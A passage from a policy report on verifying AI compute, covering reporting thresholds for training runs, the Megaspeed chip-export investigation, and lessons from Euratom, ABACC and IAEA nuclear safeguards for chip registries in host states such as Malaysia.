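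| EU energy reports | Sites above 500 kilowatts | None | Total data traffic only | Yearly reports |
| EU AI Act | None | None | Training above 10²⁵ operations, reported by the developer | In force |
| US interim final rule, 2026 | Checked against the threshold of about 760 H100s | Headquarters, owners and ultimate parent | Only to apply the recommender exception | In force, open for comment |

### Operator records in the Megaspeed case

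The investigation of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, shows why a chip seller's sales records cannot replace the operator's own records. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice is leading a criminal inquiry into possible export violations, and that American authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Investigators had asked Nvidia for its sales records on Megaspeed a month earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after the point at which Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company.

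The seller's account and the import records may both be accurate, since a company can buy from distributors or receive goods it ordered earlier. Malaysian authorities are investigating whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary later left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. An inquiry is not a finding of guilt. Sales and import records do not show where chips went after delivery or who logged in to them. If the operator had filed an up-to-date inventory and a customer list with a national authority as the chips arrived, investigators would have had something to check on the first day. A dishonest operator could have filed false lists, but investigators could then have compared them with the import records.

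### Thresholds for training

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief architect of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement. Under the 2023 order's threshold for models, Anthropic would not have had to report most of that year's Claude releases.

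In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum user called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to matter. According to the same post, Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models exceeding 10²⁶. Both points are reasonable. "Most models" leaves room for a few very large ones, which may be the ones a government cares about most. But a threshold that misses frontier models at release will miss more of them as training methods improve.

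Lowering the threshold brings in more companies. The table shows what a compute provider would see of a training run at each level, assuming H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed and a rental price of $2 an hour.

| Operations in the run | Rule or proposal that uses this figure | H100-hours | Rental cost at $2 an hour | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban in the draft agreement on superintelligence | 0.7 million | $1.4 million | 38 days |
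| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 7 million | $14 million | About a year |
| 10²⁶ | US order of 2023 | 69 million | $139 million | About 10 years |

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would apply to a small number of rich developers. At 10²⁴, many universities and start-ups could afford a reportable run. The November 2026 rule avoids part of this difficulty because it measures how much computing power a customer can use, which the provider knows from the contract, rather than how many operations went into a particular model. As a result, it covers customers who rent 760 chips for harmless work but not one who rents 700 for two years, which is long enough for a run of more than 10²⁵ operations.

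Regulators could also use a measure other than operations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. He notes that it ignores the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Compute providers also cannot observe loss, so a limit based on it would have to rely on the developer's report. A limit based on chip-hours can draw on the records of a second company with no stake in the model.

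Different reports should probably have different thresholds. Providers could report capacity and large customers above about 760 H100s, and developers could report individual runs above a higher threshold that the authority lowers by regulation every year or so. The 2023 order's threshold for clusters has aged better than its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because a company that trains many models below 10²⁶ operations still needs many chips.

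### Privacy, cost and split workloads

Cloud customers may object that reporting exposes their business to the state. A list of how much compute each customer rents can reveal that a drug company has started a large project, and a log of workloads can reveal what the project is. Bernabei and colleagues point out that private companies, rather than the armed forces, have led AI development, so a government would be asking for secrets it did not help produce. Their suggestion that monitoring should collect as little as possible applies to operator reports too. The authority could receive the customer's name and chip-hours, while the operator kept the detailed log.

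To keep the operator from rewriting that log later, the authority could require a cryptographic fingerprint of it every day. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, but changing any entry would change the fingerprint. If an inspector later had grounds to open the log, the operator would have to produce a version that matched the fingerprint. A nuclear plant's mailbox declaration works similarly and has the same weakness, since an operator can still enter false data initially. Fingerprinting addresses most of the privacy objection to customer reports, but less of the objection to high-detail reports of use, because a verifier eventually has to look at somebody's code to check those.

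The objection about cost is weaker for large customers. At $2 an hour, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year, and a provider that signs such a contract can afford to check a company register. Most of the figures are already in its billing system. Small providers, particularly resellers with a handful of staff, would find reporting harder, but customers with something to hide are likely to use them, so exempting them would defeat the registry's purpose. A registry would do better to exempt small customers and give small providers a simple form. The cloud rule proposed in 2024 erred by covering every foreign customer, however little it rented.

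Split workloads are the most serious problem. One buyer could set up five companies, each renting 700 H100s from a different provider. All five would stay below the threshold of 760, and the providers would presumably not count as linked data centers under the rule. Together the companies would have 3,500 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 83 days. No provider would have done anything wrong or been able to notice that the workload was split.

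A national authority might notice that the five companies belong to one buyer if providers reported customers well below the threshold and the authority looked for shared owners, addresses, payment accounts or login locations. A nuclear authority has the same advantage when it holds the accounts of both the reactor and the store. The buyer can respond by keeping the companies separate on paper and spreading them over several countries, so that no single authority sees more than one or two.

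Network traffic may reveal a buyer who splits a training run among providers, because chips that train one model together have to exchange updates. With five providers, each would see heavy traffic to the other four. Scher and Thiergart still expect a violator to use this kind of distributed training, and warn that several sites of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. The less data such training has to exchange, the harder its traffic will be to notice. Customer reports therefore make splitting a run slower, more expensive and riskier, but an agreement that has to rule it out would need limits on bandwidth or checks on the work itself.

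### When owner, site and customer are in three countries

Suppose a Canadian company owns 5,000 H100s in a data center in Norway and rents 2,000 of them to a company in Kenya. Each government has some claim to receive the report. Canada can compel the owner to show its records, Norway can enter the data center, and Kenya can find out who controls the customer.

Norway should receive the primary report because it is the only one of the three countries that can count, disconnect or seize the chips. If every country counts the chips on its own territory, nobody counts them twice. Similarly, in nuclear accounting, a state reports the material at its own plants even when a foreign company owns it. The operator would tell the Norwegian authority how many chips it has, who owns them and who rents them.

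Canada and Kenya should get copies of the parts that concern them, for the same reason that the IAEA compares the reports of exporters and importers. The Canadian authority could check that the owner's accounts show 5,000 chips in Norway and income from renting them. The Kenyan authority could check that the customer exists, has staff and money, and belongs to whom it says. If Kenya found that the company was an empty office whose director had never heard of it, Norway would learn something it could not have found by counting chips. Kenya has a greater interest in a report of use. Norway can verify the chip-hours, but Kenya has authority over the people who trained the model, and they may take the model there.

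Sharing reports could harm a customer that has good reason to keep its plans from its own government. A high threshold for sharing would protect most individuals, and the shared copy could include only the customer's identity and the amount of computing. The customer's government might also be the real customer, in which case it would vouch for the shell company it had set up. Canada and Norway should therefore treat the government's reply as one piece of evidence.

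American law currently takes a different approach and bases jurisdiction on the origin of the chips. Under the November 2026 rule, the operator in Norway would need a licence from the American government if the Kenyan company had a Chinese parent, even though the owner, the site and the customer were all outside the United States. It is practical for one government to apply one standard everywhere, but other governments may resent it. Bernabei and colleagues recall that France's AI Commission accused the 2023 order, which had a much narrower reach, of "reinforcing American dominance".

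Norway is an easy example because it has capable regulators. If the host state has no authority that can receive or check the report, the duty should pass to the owner's state until the host has one. Canada could require its companies to report their foreign data centers on the same form and to accept visits by its auditors as a condition of doing business at home. The auditors would still need the host's permission to enter the country, and a report to Canada would leave out any chips in the same building that belonged to someone else.

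## Euratom and other regional systems

A regional system is a single accounting and inspection body that serves several states. Its staff can compare a shipment from one member with the receipt in another without asking either government for its records. In the fullest version, the body also has its own legal powers, so it can compel an operator to answer without going through a national authority. If Canada, Norway and Kenya only exchanged copies of their compute reports, they would still have three national systems. Each would have its own law and inspectors, and each would decide what to do when the copies disagreed.

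Two regional systems account for and control nuclear material. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has the power to do so in the 27 EU member states. ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, operates above the two countries' national authorities, which continue their own work.

### Euratom's powers over operators

A 1957 treaty established Euratom, and the European Commission runs its safeguards. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) describes these safeguards as an exclusive competence of Euratom, so a member state cannot run them itself. The Commission also acts as the members' state system for particular reporting duties to the IAEA, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* (2018).

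The safeguards chapter of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires the Commission to make sure that nobody diverts nuclear material from the uses its holders have declared. This duty is broader than the IAEA's task of detecting diversion to weapons or unknown purposes. The chapter also lets Euratom inspect civil material in France, which is allowed to have nuclear weapons.

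Under Euratom, operators have duties directly to the Commission. They must describe their plants to it, keep operating records and produce them on request, and tell their national authority what they have sent. An ordinary national authority could change the figures before the IAEA sees them. If a ministry in a Euratom state wanted to hide something, it would have to persuade the operator to lie to the Commission.

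The Commission recruits its own inspectors, who have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need to check the material. A government can send officials to accompany them, but those officials must not delay the inspection. If someone refuses the inspectors entry, the Commission applies for an order from the President of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. When waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can order the inspection itself and seek the court's approval afterwards. Once an inspection has been ordered, the national government must ensure that the inspectors get access.

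The penalties for an operator start with a warning and the loss of financial or technical help. The Commission can also put the operator under an outside administrator for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. An appeal suspends the penalty unless the court orders immediate enforcement. If a member state ignores an order to end an infringement, the Commission can take the state directly to court.

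Euratom's software checks whether declarations are on time and consistent, and matches shipments with receipts across the EU, much as the IAEA does for transfers between states.

Euratom members can do without their own safeguards inspectors, but some still keep them. In *Implementation of Safeguards Inspection Regimes in Euratom Member States*, Calvez, Bon Nguyen and colleagues (2021) surveyed ten members and found national inspectors in Finland, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Sweden. Belgium, France, Ireland, Latvia and Slovenia had no dedicated team, though their officials sometimes accompanied international inspectors.

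### Duplicated work and the New Partnership Approach

In 1973 the IAEA and Euratom signed an agreement on applying safeguards together in Euratom's member states without nuclear weapons. It took effect in 1977 and required the two organizations to avoid unnecessary duplication. But Euratom already provided level II assurance, meaning that it continuously verified the operators' accounts, and the IAEA still had to reach its own conclusions about the same material. The IAEA therefore had its own inspectors present, who observed Euratom inspectors at some plants and worked with them in joint teams at others.

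In *Safeguards in the European Union*, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, who were both IAEA safeguards officials, describe the waste that followed. Fuel fabrication plants took up 60 percent of the inspection effort under the agreement. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis in Euratom countries, and Euratom presumably took at least as many, although about half the combined number would have been enough. The two bodies were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

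In April 1992 Hans Blix, for the IAEA, and the European commissioner responsible for Euratom signed the New Partnership Approach. The two bodies would plan inspections together, use the same instruments and methods, and share laboratories, research and training. Under the principle of "one job, one person", one inspector from either body would do a task that had taken two, with quality checks on the result.

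At an ordinary power reactor, for example, the new scheme provided for one full inventory check and three shorter visits a year, plus inspections when spent fuel left. A single inspector from either body could make the shorter visits. The IAEA did not have to rely on a Euratom inspector's account of what happened between visits, because the surveillance units were sealed, could reveal tampering and recorded where they were installed. Staff from both bodies reviewed the results together in Luxembourg.

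| IAEA inspections | Person-days a year before | Person-days a year after |
|---|---|---|
| First plant making mixed plutonium and uranium fuel | About 650 | About 330, with the plant not fully operating |
| Second plant making mixed fuel | About 410 | 290 in 1993, with 150 planned |
| A low enriched uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| All the Euratom states without nuclear weapons | About 3,000 | About 1,200 |

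Better cooperation explains only part of the fall from 3,000 to 1,200 person-days, because two large facilities also shut down. The three plants in the table account for 825 of the 1,800 person-days saved, and one of these plants was running below capacity. The German plant is the most convincing example of savings from cooperation, since Thorstensen and Chitumbo mention no drop in its production. The IAEA redirected some of the saved time to the former Soviet states, which needed safeguards for the first time as independent countries.

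### Can a bloc inspect itself?

A sceptic could say that Euratom is a group of governments certifying one another. Its members trade nuclear fuel among themselves, and its founders also tasked it with developing nuclear power. This is the same conflict of interest that arises when an energy ministry runs a state system. If every member wanted to hide the same thing, matching accounts would show only that they had coordinated their reports.

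The main reply is that the IAEA never accepted Euratom's findings as final. Blix told the IAEA's Board in June 1992 that delegating safeguards to a partner would be unacceptable, and that the agency had to have all the information it needed and be able to draw independent conclusions. Euratom's members are also unlikely to all want to hide the same thing. A country that secretly began a weapons programme would alarm its neighbours first, and the inspectors work for the Commission, not for that country.

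This is a good answer for the members without nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for France. Calvez and colleagues report that Euratom alone carries out about 300 inspections a year there, while only about 20 involve the IAEA. The French government has no safeguards inspectorate of its own, so other countries depend almost entirely on Euratom for assurance about most French civil material. They can tolerate this because France already has nuclear weapons and would gain little by diverting fuel from a power station. A regional compute system would have no equivalent of the IAEA above it, so other countries would have to rely on it alone for assurance about every member, and those members might gain a great deal from diversion.

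### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

ABACC answers the same criticism by having Brazilians inspect Argentine plants and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones, so the inspectors have a reason to be suspicious. ABACC says this keeps the results impartial. In 2009, Brazilian experts made 58 visits to Argentina and Argentine inspectors made 60 to Brazil, according to the news agency IPS.

Argentina and Brazil founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991, after years of competition in nuclear technology. At the end of that year, they signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that gave the IAEA the right to verify ABACC's findings and make its own measurements. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) counts 75 plants and other locations under the system, including a few still under construction. ABACC made 114 inspections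 in 2020, which took 889 inspector-days including preparation and follow-up, or nearly eight inspector-days each.

ABACC's inspectors are not permanent staff. Before an inspection, they collect the plant's accounts and the inspection plan from ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. Afterwards, they write a report that must be complete enough for someone else to follow up. Headquarters reviews the report and sends its conclusions to the national authority. Unresolved discrepancies go to ABACC's governing commission, which can declare a country in breach, obliging it to correct the problem. Unlike Euratom, ABACC has no list of penalties for operators. NTI, an American non-profit organisation, says the IAEA would refer a case of non-compliance to the UN Security Council.

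| | Cooperating national systems | Euratom | ABACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the operators' day-to-day accounting rules | Each national authority | The Commission | National authorities, under common procedures |
| Who inspects | Each state's own staff | Commission employees | Inspectors from the other country |
| Who can punish an operator | Its own government | The Commission, subject to the court | Its own government |
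| Main weakness | A government can protect its own operators | The members may share an interest | Two governments may agree to be lenient |

Marzo and colleagues consider ABACC a success, but they work for it, and a good record of inspections does not show how it would handle a serious breach. Inspectors from a rival country have good reason to look for problems, but their governments may be less willing to act on what they find, since an accusation invites one in return. The IAEA's presence at the inspections makes it harder for the two governments to quietly agree to overlook each other's violations.

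### What Britain had to build

Euratom had kept the central accounts for all of Britain's civil nuclear plants. After voting to leave the EU, Britain also decided to leave Euratom, so it needed its own state system. The government gave the job to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already regulated nuclear safety and security but had only a supporting role in safeguards.

Staff took the longest to put in place. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, said the ONR would need 20 more inspectors for a system similar to Euratom's and that each took five years to train. By that estimate, an inspector recruited in 2017 would still have been in training when the ONR took over at the end of 2020. In 2018 the business department put the whole team, including accountants and reporting specialists, at 30 to 35 people. World Nuclear News' *UK's post-Brexit nuclear plans face scrutiny*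 reports that a list of risks leaked that May marked recruitment and training, funding, and a new IT system for tracking material as "red".

In January 2019, two months before Britain was due to leave Euratom, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had a team of 20 people in post, according to a parliamentary debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Motion to Approve* (2019). The government planned to meet its international obligations from the first day and match Euratom's standard by December 2020. In DWP's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2020), a minister wrote that the ONR had been ready for the first stage by March 2019. Britain's departure was then postponed, and a transition period kept Euratom in charge until 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020, when the ONR took over (ONR, 2020). The 20-person system therefore never had to run on its own in 2019, and how well it would have coped is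 unknown.

It was also expensive. *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (BEIS, 2018), an assessment by the business department, estimated the ONR's start-up costs at about £12 million and its running costs at £8.6 million to £9.5 million a year. Britain had been contributing about £5 million a year to Euratom's safeguards. The same assessment put Euratom's safeguards spending for the entire EU at £23.8 million, so Britain expected to spend well over a third as much on itself alone. Britain is an unusually demanding case, however. *The Draft Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations 20XX* (BEIS, 2020) estimated costs of £123 million over ten years, including inflation and a 20 percent allowance for optimism bias, and attributed £59 million of this to one site, Sellafield.

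That later assessment considered charging the cost to the industry and identified the risk that new holders would be less likely to come forward if registration led to a bill. The risk applies equally to chips, but a compute registry could avoid it by making registration free and charging only large operators for inspections.

British operators had described their plants in Euratom's format, so the ONR will have documents in both that format and the international one until July 2029, nearly a decade after Britain left Euratom. A member that leaves a regional compute system would also have records in two formats, and chips would keep moving while it hired inspectors. The system's founding law could reduce the disruption by giving every member a current copy of its own accounts and requiring long notice of departure.

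### A regional compute system for the EU

The Euratom treaty covers only nuclear material, so the Commission cannot use it to count chips. It is a useful benchmark for compute registries, but the comparison is an inference and does not describe an existing EU plan.

| Euratom's power | Closest EU equivalent for compute | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Operators describe each plant | Energy reports from data centers above 500 kilowatts, with location and server capacity | The number and model of the chips, and their owners |
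| Operators account for material | Developers' notices of large training runs | A duty on everyone who holds chips, and a record of transfers |
| Inspectors can enter at all times | The AI Office's demands for documents, and the Commission's inspections of companies in competition cases | A right to enter a data center and count |
| Penalties up to removal of the material | Fines on developers of models | Fines for unregistered chips, and power to seize or disconnect them |

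The EU has a stronger reason than most regions to keep a common account of chips, because it has no customs checks between its members. Suppose a Dutch distributor imports 10,000 chips, sends 4,000 to Finland and 3,000 to Spain, and keeps the rest. The Finnish buyers register 4,000 and the Spanish buyers register 2,800. Each national account balances by itself, and the missing 200 appear only when someone compares the Dutch and Spanish entries. A regional registry would make that comparison automatically, as Euratom does for uranium.

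A provision in the current Euratom rules, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), would transfer well to compute registries. If a company from outside the EU controls an installation, the local management must fulfil all the reporting duties. Under the same rule for compute, the manager of an American cloud company's data center in Ireland would have to report the center's chips, even if the head office objected.

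The other provision lets a national authority group small holders into a single entry and supervise them itself, provided that together they hold no more than one effective kilogram. For chips, a national authority could report all its universities as one group, capped at, say, 1,000 H100s. Euratom lets a country set up several groups, but a compute registry should probably allow only one, because otherwise the country could add a group whenever it reached the cap.

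The procedure for updating Euratom's rules would be much too slow for chips, because several generations of AI chips can appear during one update. The European Commission (2025) found in a 2022 evaluation that the 2005 rules had gradually become less effective, mainly because technology had changed. It proposed new rules in 2023. These took effect in July 2025, and some of the new reporting forms will follow in October 2028.

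National security is a harder limit, because the EU treaties leave it to each member state. An ordinary EU law could probably require commercial data centers to register, since the AI Act already places duties on commercial developers. Extending that requirement to intelligence agencies would take an agreement among the member states, which have so far shown no sign of wanting one.

### France's exemption

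France offers a partial precedent for members with sensitive compute. The Euratom rules do not apply to French material or installations assigned to defence, and France agrees the procedures with the Commission for those it might assign to defence later. Operators of plants that alternate between civil and defence work, or do both at once, must still describe the plants to the Commission, with national security exceptions for plants that do both at once. The full accounting rules apply to the civil material in both types of plant.

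This last point is the part worth copying, because a data center that rents a tenth of its chips to the army would still account for the other nine tenths. Euratom also inspects France despite its partial exemption. It began unannounced visits to French power reactors in 2013, and Calvez and colleagues report that the inspection effort there rose by about 60 percent.

France is a poor model in two other respects. The exemption leaves out even the total amount of defence material, whereas INFCIRC/153 requires a state to report how much it has withdrawn for submarines. If a registry copied the French rule, its inspectors could not distinguish a military cluster from a smuggled one. The exemption also applies only to France, the one member with nuclear-weapon-state status. No treaty gives any country a special status for compute, so every member with an army could claim the same treatment. A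 rule based on current use would also be very hard to check, because a technician can switch a chip from a civil job to a military one in seconds. It would be safer to exempt listed chips for a fixed period.

### Rivals and small host states

ABACC's Argentine secretary suggested to IPS that the agency's model could help in the Middle East, on the Korean peninsula, or between India and Pakistan, but none of them has adopted it. *Brazil-Argentina Critical Minerals Cooperation*, from the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, draws lessons from ABACC for minerals such as lithium and niobium, so the model has at least been considered outside the nuclear field. Applying it to AI chips goes a step further and is this report's inference.

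Argentina and Brazil cooperated for 11 years before they founded ABACC, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that mutual inspection will create trust between the United States and China. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* traces the cooperation to a 1980 agreement between their military governments, followed by informal meetings of technical experts and a joint declaration by elected presidents in 1985. Neither country had nuclear weapons to protect, and both could gain access to technology and markets by proving that they did not want any.

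Rivals can begin with less than ABACC's full system. American and Chinese inspectors might count chips at a few listed commercial sites in each other's countries without examining the software. Each side would reasonably worry that the inspectors were spies, since the sites would hold valuable models. ABACC and the IAEA dealt with a similar problem at enrichment plants, which are among the most sensitive nuclear facilities, by agreeing beforehand on procedures for unannounced visits and surface samples. But if the United States and China disagreed about a result, they would have no equivalent of the IAEA to make an independent measurement.

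A group of small host states would have less reason to fear one another and would benefit more from sharing staff. They would find Euratom difficult to copy, because its inspectors' right of entry depends on a court that all the members obey, and few other regions have such a court. They could more easily follow ABACC, in which each state keeps its own authority and lends inspectors to check the others. In a group of four or five, two governments would find it harder to settle a case between themselves than in ABACC, which has only two members, especially if the inspectors rotated.

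The members of such a group might also share a reason to be lenient, such as dependence on the same few foreign cloud companies for investment. Inspectors from a neighbouring country would not correct for that. The United States, or another state that supplied the chips, would probably want what the IAEA insisted on with Euratom and ABACC: access to the records, a place on the inspections and the right to take its own readings.

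## Building capacity in states that host large data centers

Foreign inspectors can check a host state's chip accounts only if the state keeps them. On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he could not see what law his government would use to investigate Speedmatrix, the local unit of Megaspeed, if the company had bought its GPUs for its own use in data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). His ministry already sent officials to data centers, where they could look at the servers, but by his account it had no legal ground for questioning the company that owned them.

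To keep a registry, a state needs a law that requires holders to report, staff trained to understand the reports, a data system that can match one report with another, and the ability to inspect. Inspection requires access to buildings, equipment to read chip identifiers, and practice in using both. A state with a good law but no data system would receive spreadsheets in different formats and struggle to match them. A state with everything except the ability to inspect could tell that two reports disagreed but not which was false.

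### How the IAEA helps national authorities

The IAEA has helped states build all four parts for decades. For the law, it offers legal advice and a model regulation that governments can adapt. The regulation's 29 articles cover licences, records, reports, inspections and the protection of confidential information. For staff, it offers training courses and guides, including advice on how to train, qualify and retain national inspectors.

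Since 2004 the IAEA has also sent advisory missions to review state systems. Its guidelines for these missions (IAEA, 2021) describe a voluntary peer review that any state with a safeguards agreement can request. Preparation takes six to nine months. A team of IAEA staff and outside experts then spends three to seven working days in the country examining the law, the accounts, import and export controls, the information system, national inspections and staffing. It can also visit plants. The state receives a report with recommendations, which it can use to draw up an action plan, and it may invite the team back.

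The guidelines stress that a mission is not an inspection. Officials who want help have a reason to show the team their worst database, which they would be unlikely to show an inspector. But a government with something to hide can choose not to request a mission. Missions are also rare. The IAEA carried out 24 in 23 countries between 2004 and October 2021. At that pace, reviewing all 183 states where it applied safeguards in 2019 would take around 130 years, although many have very little to review.

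States that lack software or staff need more than a few days of advice. In 2019 the IAEA began to develop an initiative to strengthen national authorities, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020). This became COMPASS, which assembles a package of legal help, training, equipment, software and expert advice for each state. The IAEA launched it in 2020 and first tried it in seven states: Bolivia, Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia now also host or plan very large data centers, so their nuclear officials could tell colleagues what it is like to take part in such a programme.

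There is little evidence that this assistance improves states' nuclear material accounts. Counts of missions and participants measure only effort. A rough measure of results is the number of states for which the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, which rose from 69 in 2019 to 75 in 2024. Over the same period, the number of states with an Additional Protocol still waiting for that conclusion fell from 62 to 61. Progress is slow, and the conclusion depends on much besides the quality of the national authority. An assistance programme for compute registries should record from the start how many reports arrive late, how many need correction and how many deliveries remain unmatched, so that donors can tell whether their money is helping.

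### What went wrong with the small quantities protocol

States with little or no nuclear material seemed to need hardly any capacity. The small quantities protocol, whose standard text went to the IAEA's Board of Governors in 1974, therefore excused them from most safeguards procedures. A state qualified if it had no nuclear material in a facility and its holdings stayed below certain limits, such as ten tonnes of natural uranium, which the IAEA counts as one significant quantity.

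The arrangement spared small governments a good deal of paperwork, but it was circular. A state was exempt because it held little material, yet the exemption meant it did not have to send the initial inventory that would have shown how much it held. The IAEA also could not use its ordinary inspection rights to find out.

Under the original small quantities protocol, a state could build a reactor and keep its exemption until it was about to bring in nuclear material. Saudi Arabia built a small research reactor in Riyadh under that version and gave up the protocol only at the end of 2024. A national authority in that position has only a few months to learn procedures that others have practised for decades.

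In 2005 the Board found the standard text of the protocol inadequate and revised it. States that have or plan a nuclear facility cannot use the new version, which also restores the requirement for an initial report and the IAEA's right to make ad hoc and special inspections. But the IAEA could not impose the revision, because each protocol is an agreement with a state. Only four states with a protocol in operation amended it in 2019, and 15 still had the original text in 2024.

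A compute agreement will probably have a light regime for states with few chips, but a state can outgrow it much faster than it could build a reactor. One shipment could take a country from 500 chips to 20,000. The light regime should therefore end when a government approves a large data center, well before the chips arrive. Every state should file an initial inventory, even if it lists only a single university cluster. The light regime should also expire after, say, three years unless both sides renew it, so that nobody has to persuade a reluctant government to give it up.

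### Malaysia

Data centers rose from 0.4 percent of Malaysia's approved investment in 2021 to 43.9 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The government has approved 117 data center projects. Running capacity is 1.4 gigawatts, and people in the industry estimate that about half of it serves the Chinese market. If all 1.4 gigawatts powered AI chips, at 1.3 kilowatts per H100 including its share of supporting equipment, Malaysia would have about 1.1 million H100s. The true number must be much lower, because ordinary cloud servers use part of the power.

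Planned capacity is even harder to establish. The consultancy JLL expects capacity in the state of Johor alone to rise eightfold to 7 gigawatts, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Another firm, Arizton, describes a 6-gigawatt pipeline for Southeast Asia, led by Malaysia, according to Stan's *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (2026). The two firms may define a planned project differently, but a host government should not have to choose between consultants' estimates to learn what companies are building on its territory.

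Malaysia's main rule on AI chips, announced by the trade ministry (MITI) on 14 July 2025, requires a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or move them through the country. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) bases the rule on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, a "catch-all" clause for goods that are not on the control list. The clause requires exporters to give 30 days' notice if they know or have reason to suspect that the goods will be misused. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* notes that the clause is about weapons of mass destruction. Using it let Malaysia act quickly without a new statute, but it is an awkward basis for controlling chips that mostly run commercial software, and exporters could argue that they suspected nothing.

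Another gap in the rule is that companies need a permit to take the chips out of Malaysia but not to bring them in, so the government has been asking about decreases in the stock but not increases. When MITI set out in November to learn whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips, it had to ask the customs service what had arrived, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Data centers also don't have to tell the government who their customers are.

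Malaysia now plans to fill some of these gaps. Johari wants companies that apply to build data centers to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs they will import. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* describes a plan to compare declared imports with electricity use. It warns that chips vary in power draw and that nobody would physically audit the sites.

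That criticism is right about moderate losses. A site that declares 10,000 H100s would draw about 13 megawatts at full load. If the operator secretly shipped 2,000 of them abroad, the maximum load would fall to 10.4 megawatts. A site with all its chips would show the same reading if they were busy only part of the time, and the operator could hide the loss by running older servers in the empty racks. The method would still expose a company that declared 10,000 chips but used only 2 megawatts. It is a cheap way to decide which sites to visit, provided that someone has the authority to visit them.

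The disclosure rules will also exclude GPUs that are not under American export controls, according to The Star (Johari 2026). This would ease the burden on small firms, but Malaysia would be counting the chips that concern the US government rather than the computing capacity in its own territory. Large clusters of Chinese-made chips might never be reported. Taiwan's safeguards agreement, which is also tied to a list, left a similar gap.

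Separately, Malaysia's economy ministry expects to bring a Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill to the cabinet in 2027. Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026) reports that the bill deals with energy, water and benefits to the local economy. A chip register would fit easily into the same bill, so operators would file one return instead of two.

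### Other host states

The table shows that the other host states have different strengths. Its capacity figures come from announcements and count power for all kinds of computing unless the project is specifically for AI.

| Host state | Capacity | Body that could count the chips | Rules that already exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 1.4 GW running | Trade ministry, with customs | Permit to export US AI chips, none to import them |
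| Singapore | More than 1.4 GW in 2024 | Customs, or the infocomm regulator that allocates new data center capacity | Controls on strategic exports, and fraud law for false statements to sellers |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW campus planned in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 MW due in 2026 | The federal office for export control and non-proliferation | National export controls, and conditions in US licences |
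| Saudi Arabia | 1.9 GW planned by 2030 by Humain, a state-owned AI company | The communications regulator, which oversees cloud and data center services | Conditions in US licences |

Singapore has the strongest administration of the four. It stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because they strained its land, water and power, so it has had to decide which companies get capacity and why. Its weakness is that chips can pass through companies registered there without reaching a local data center. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports the government's statement that it does not condone companies using Singapore to break other countries' laws, and that it had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States during its 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. If so, the United States was partly responsible for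 the gap, because even a competent investigator needs the seller's records, which were held abroad.

The United Arab Emirates quickly built a system to account for its nuclear material. It set up a nuclear regulator in 2009, recruited a former head of staff of the American regulator to run it, and began commercial operation of its first power reactor in 2021. It didn't have time to train enough experts of its own, but it could afford to hire experienced people. It could staff a chip registry the same way. But the state has a large stake in the AI industry through companies such as G42, as Saudi Arabia does through Humain, so both governments would have to keep their interests as shareholders from influencing the registry.

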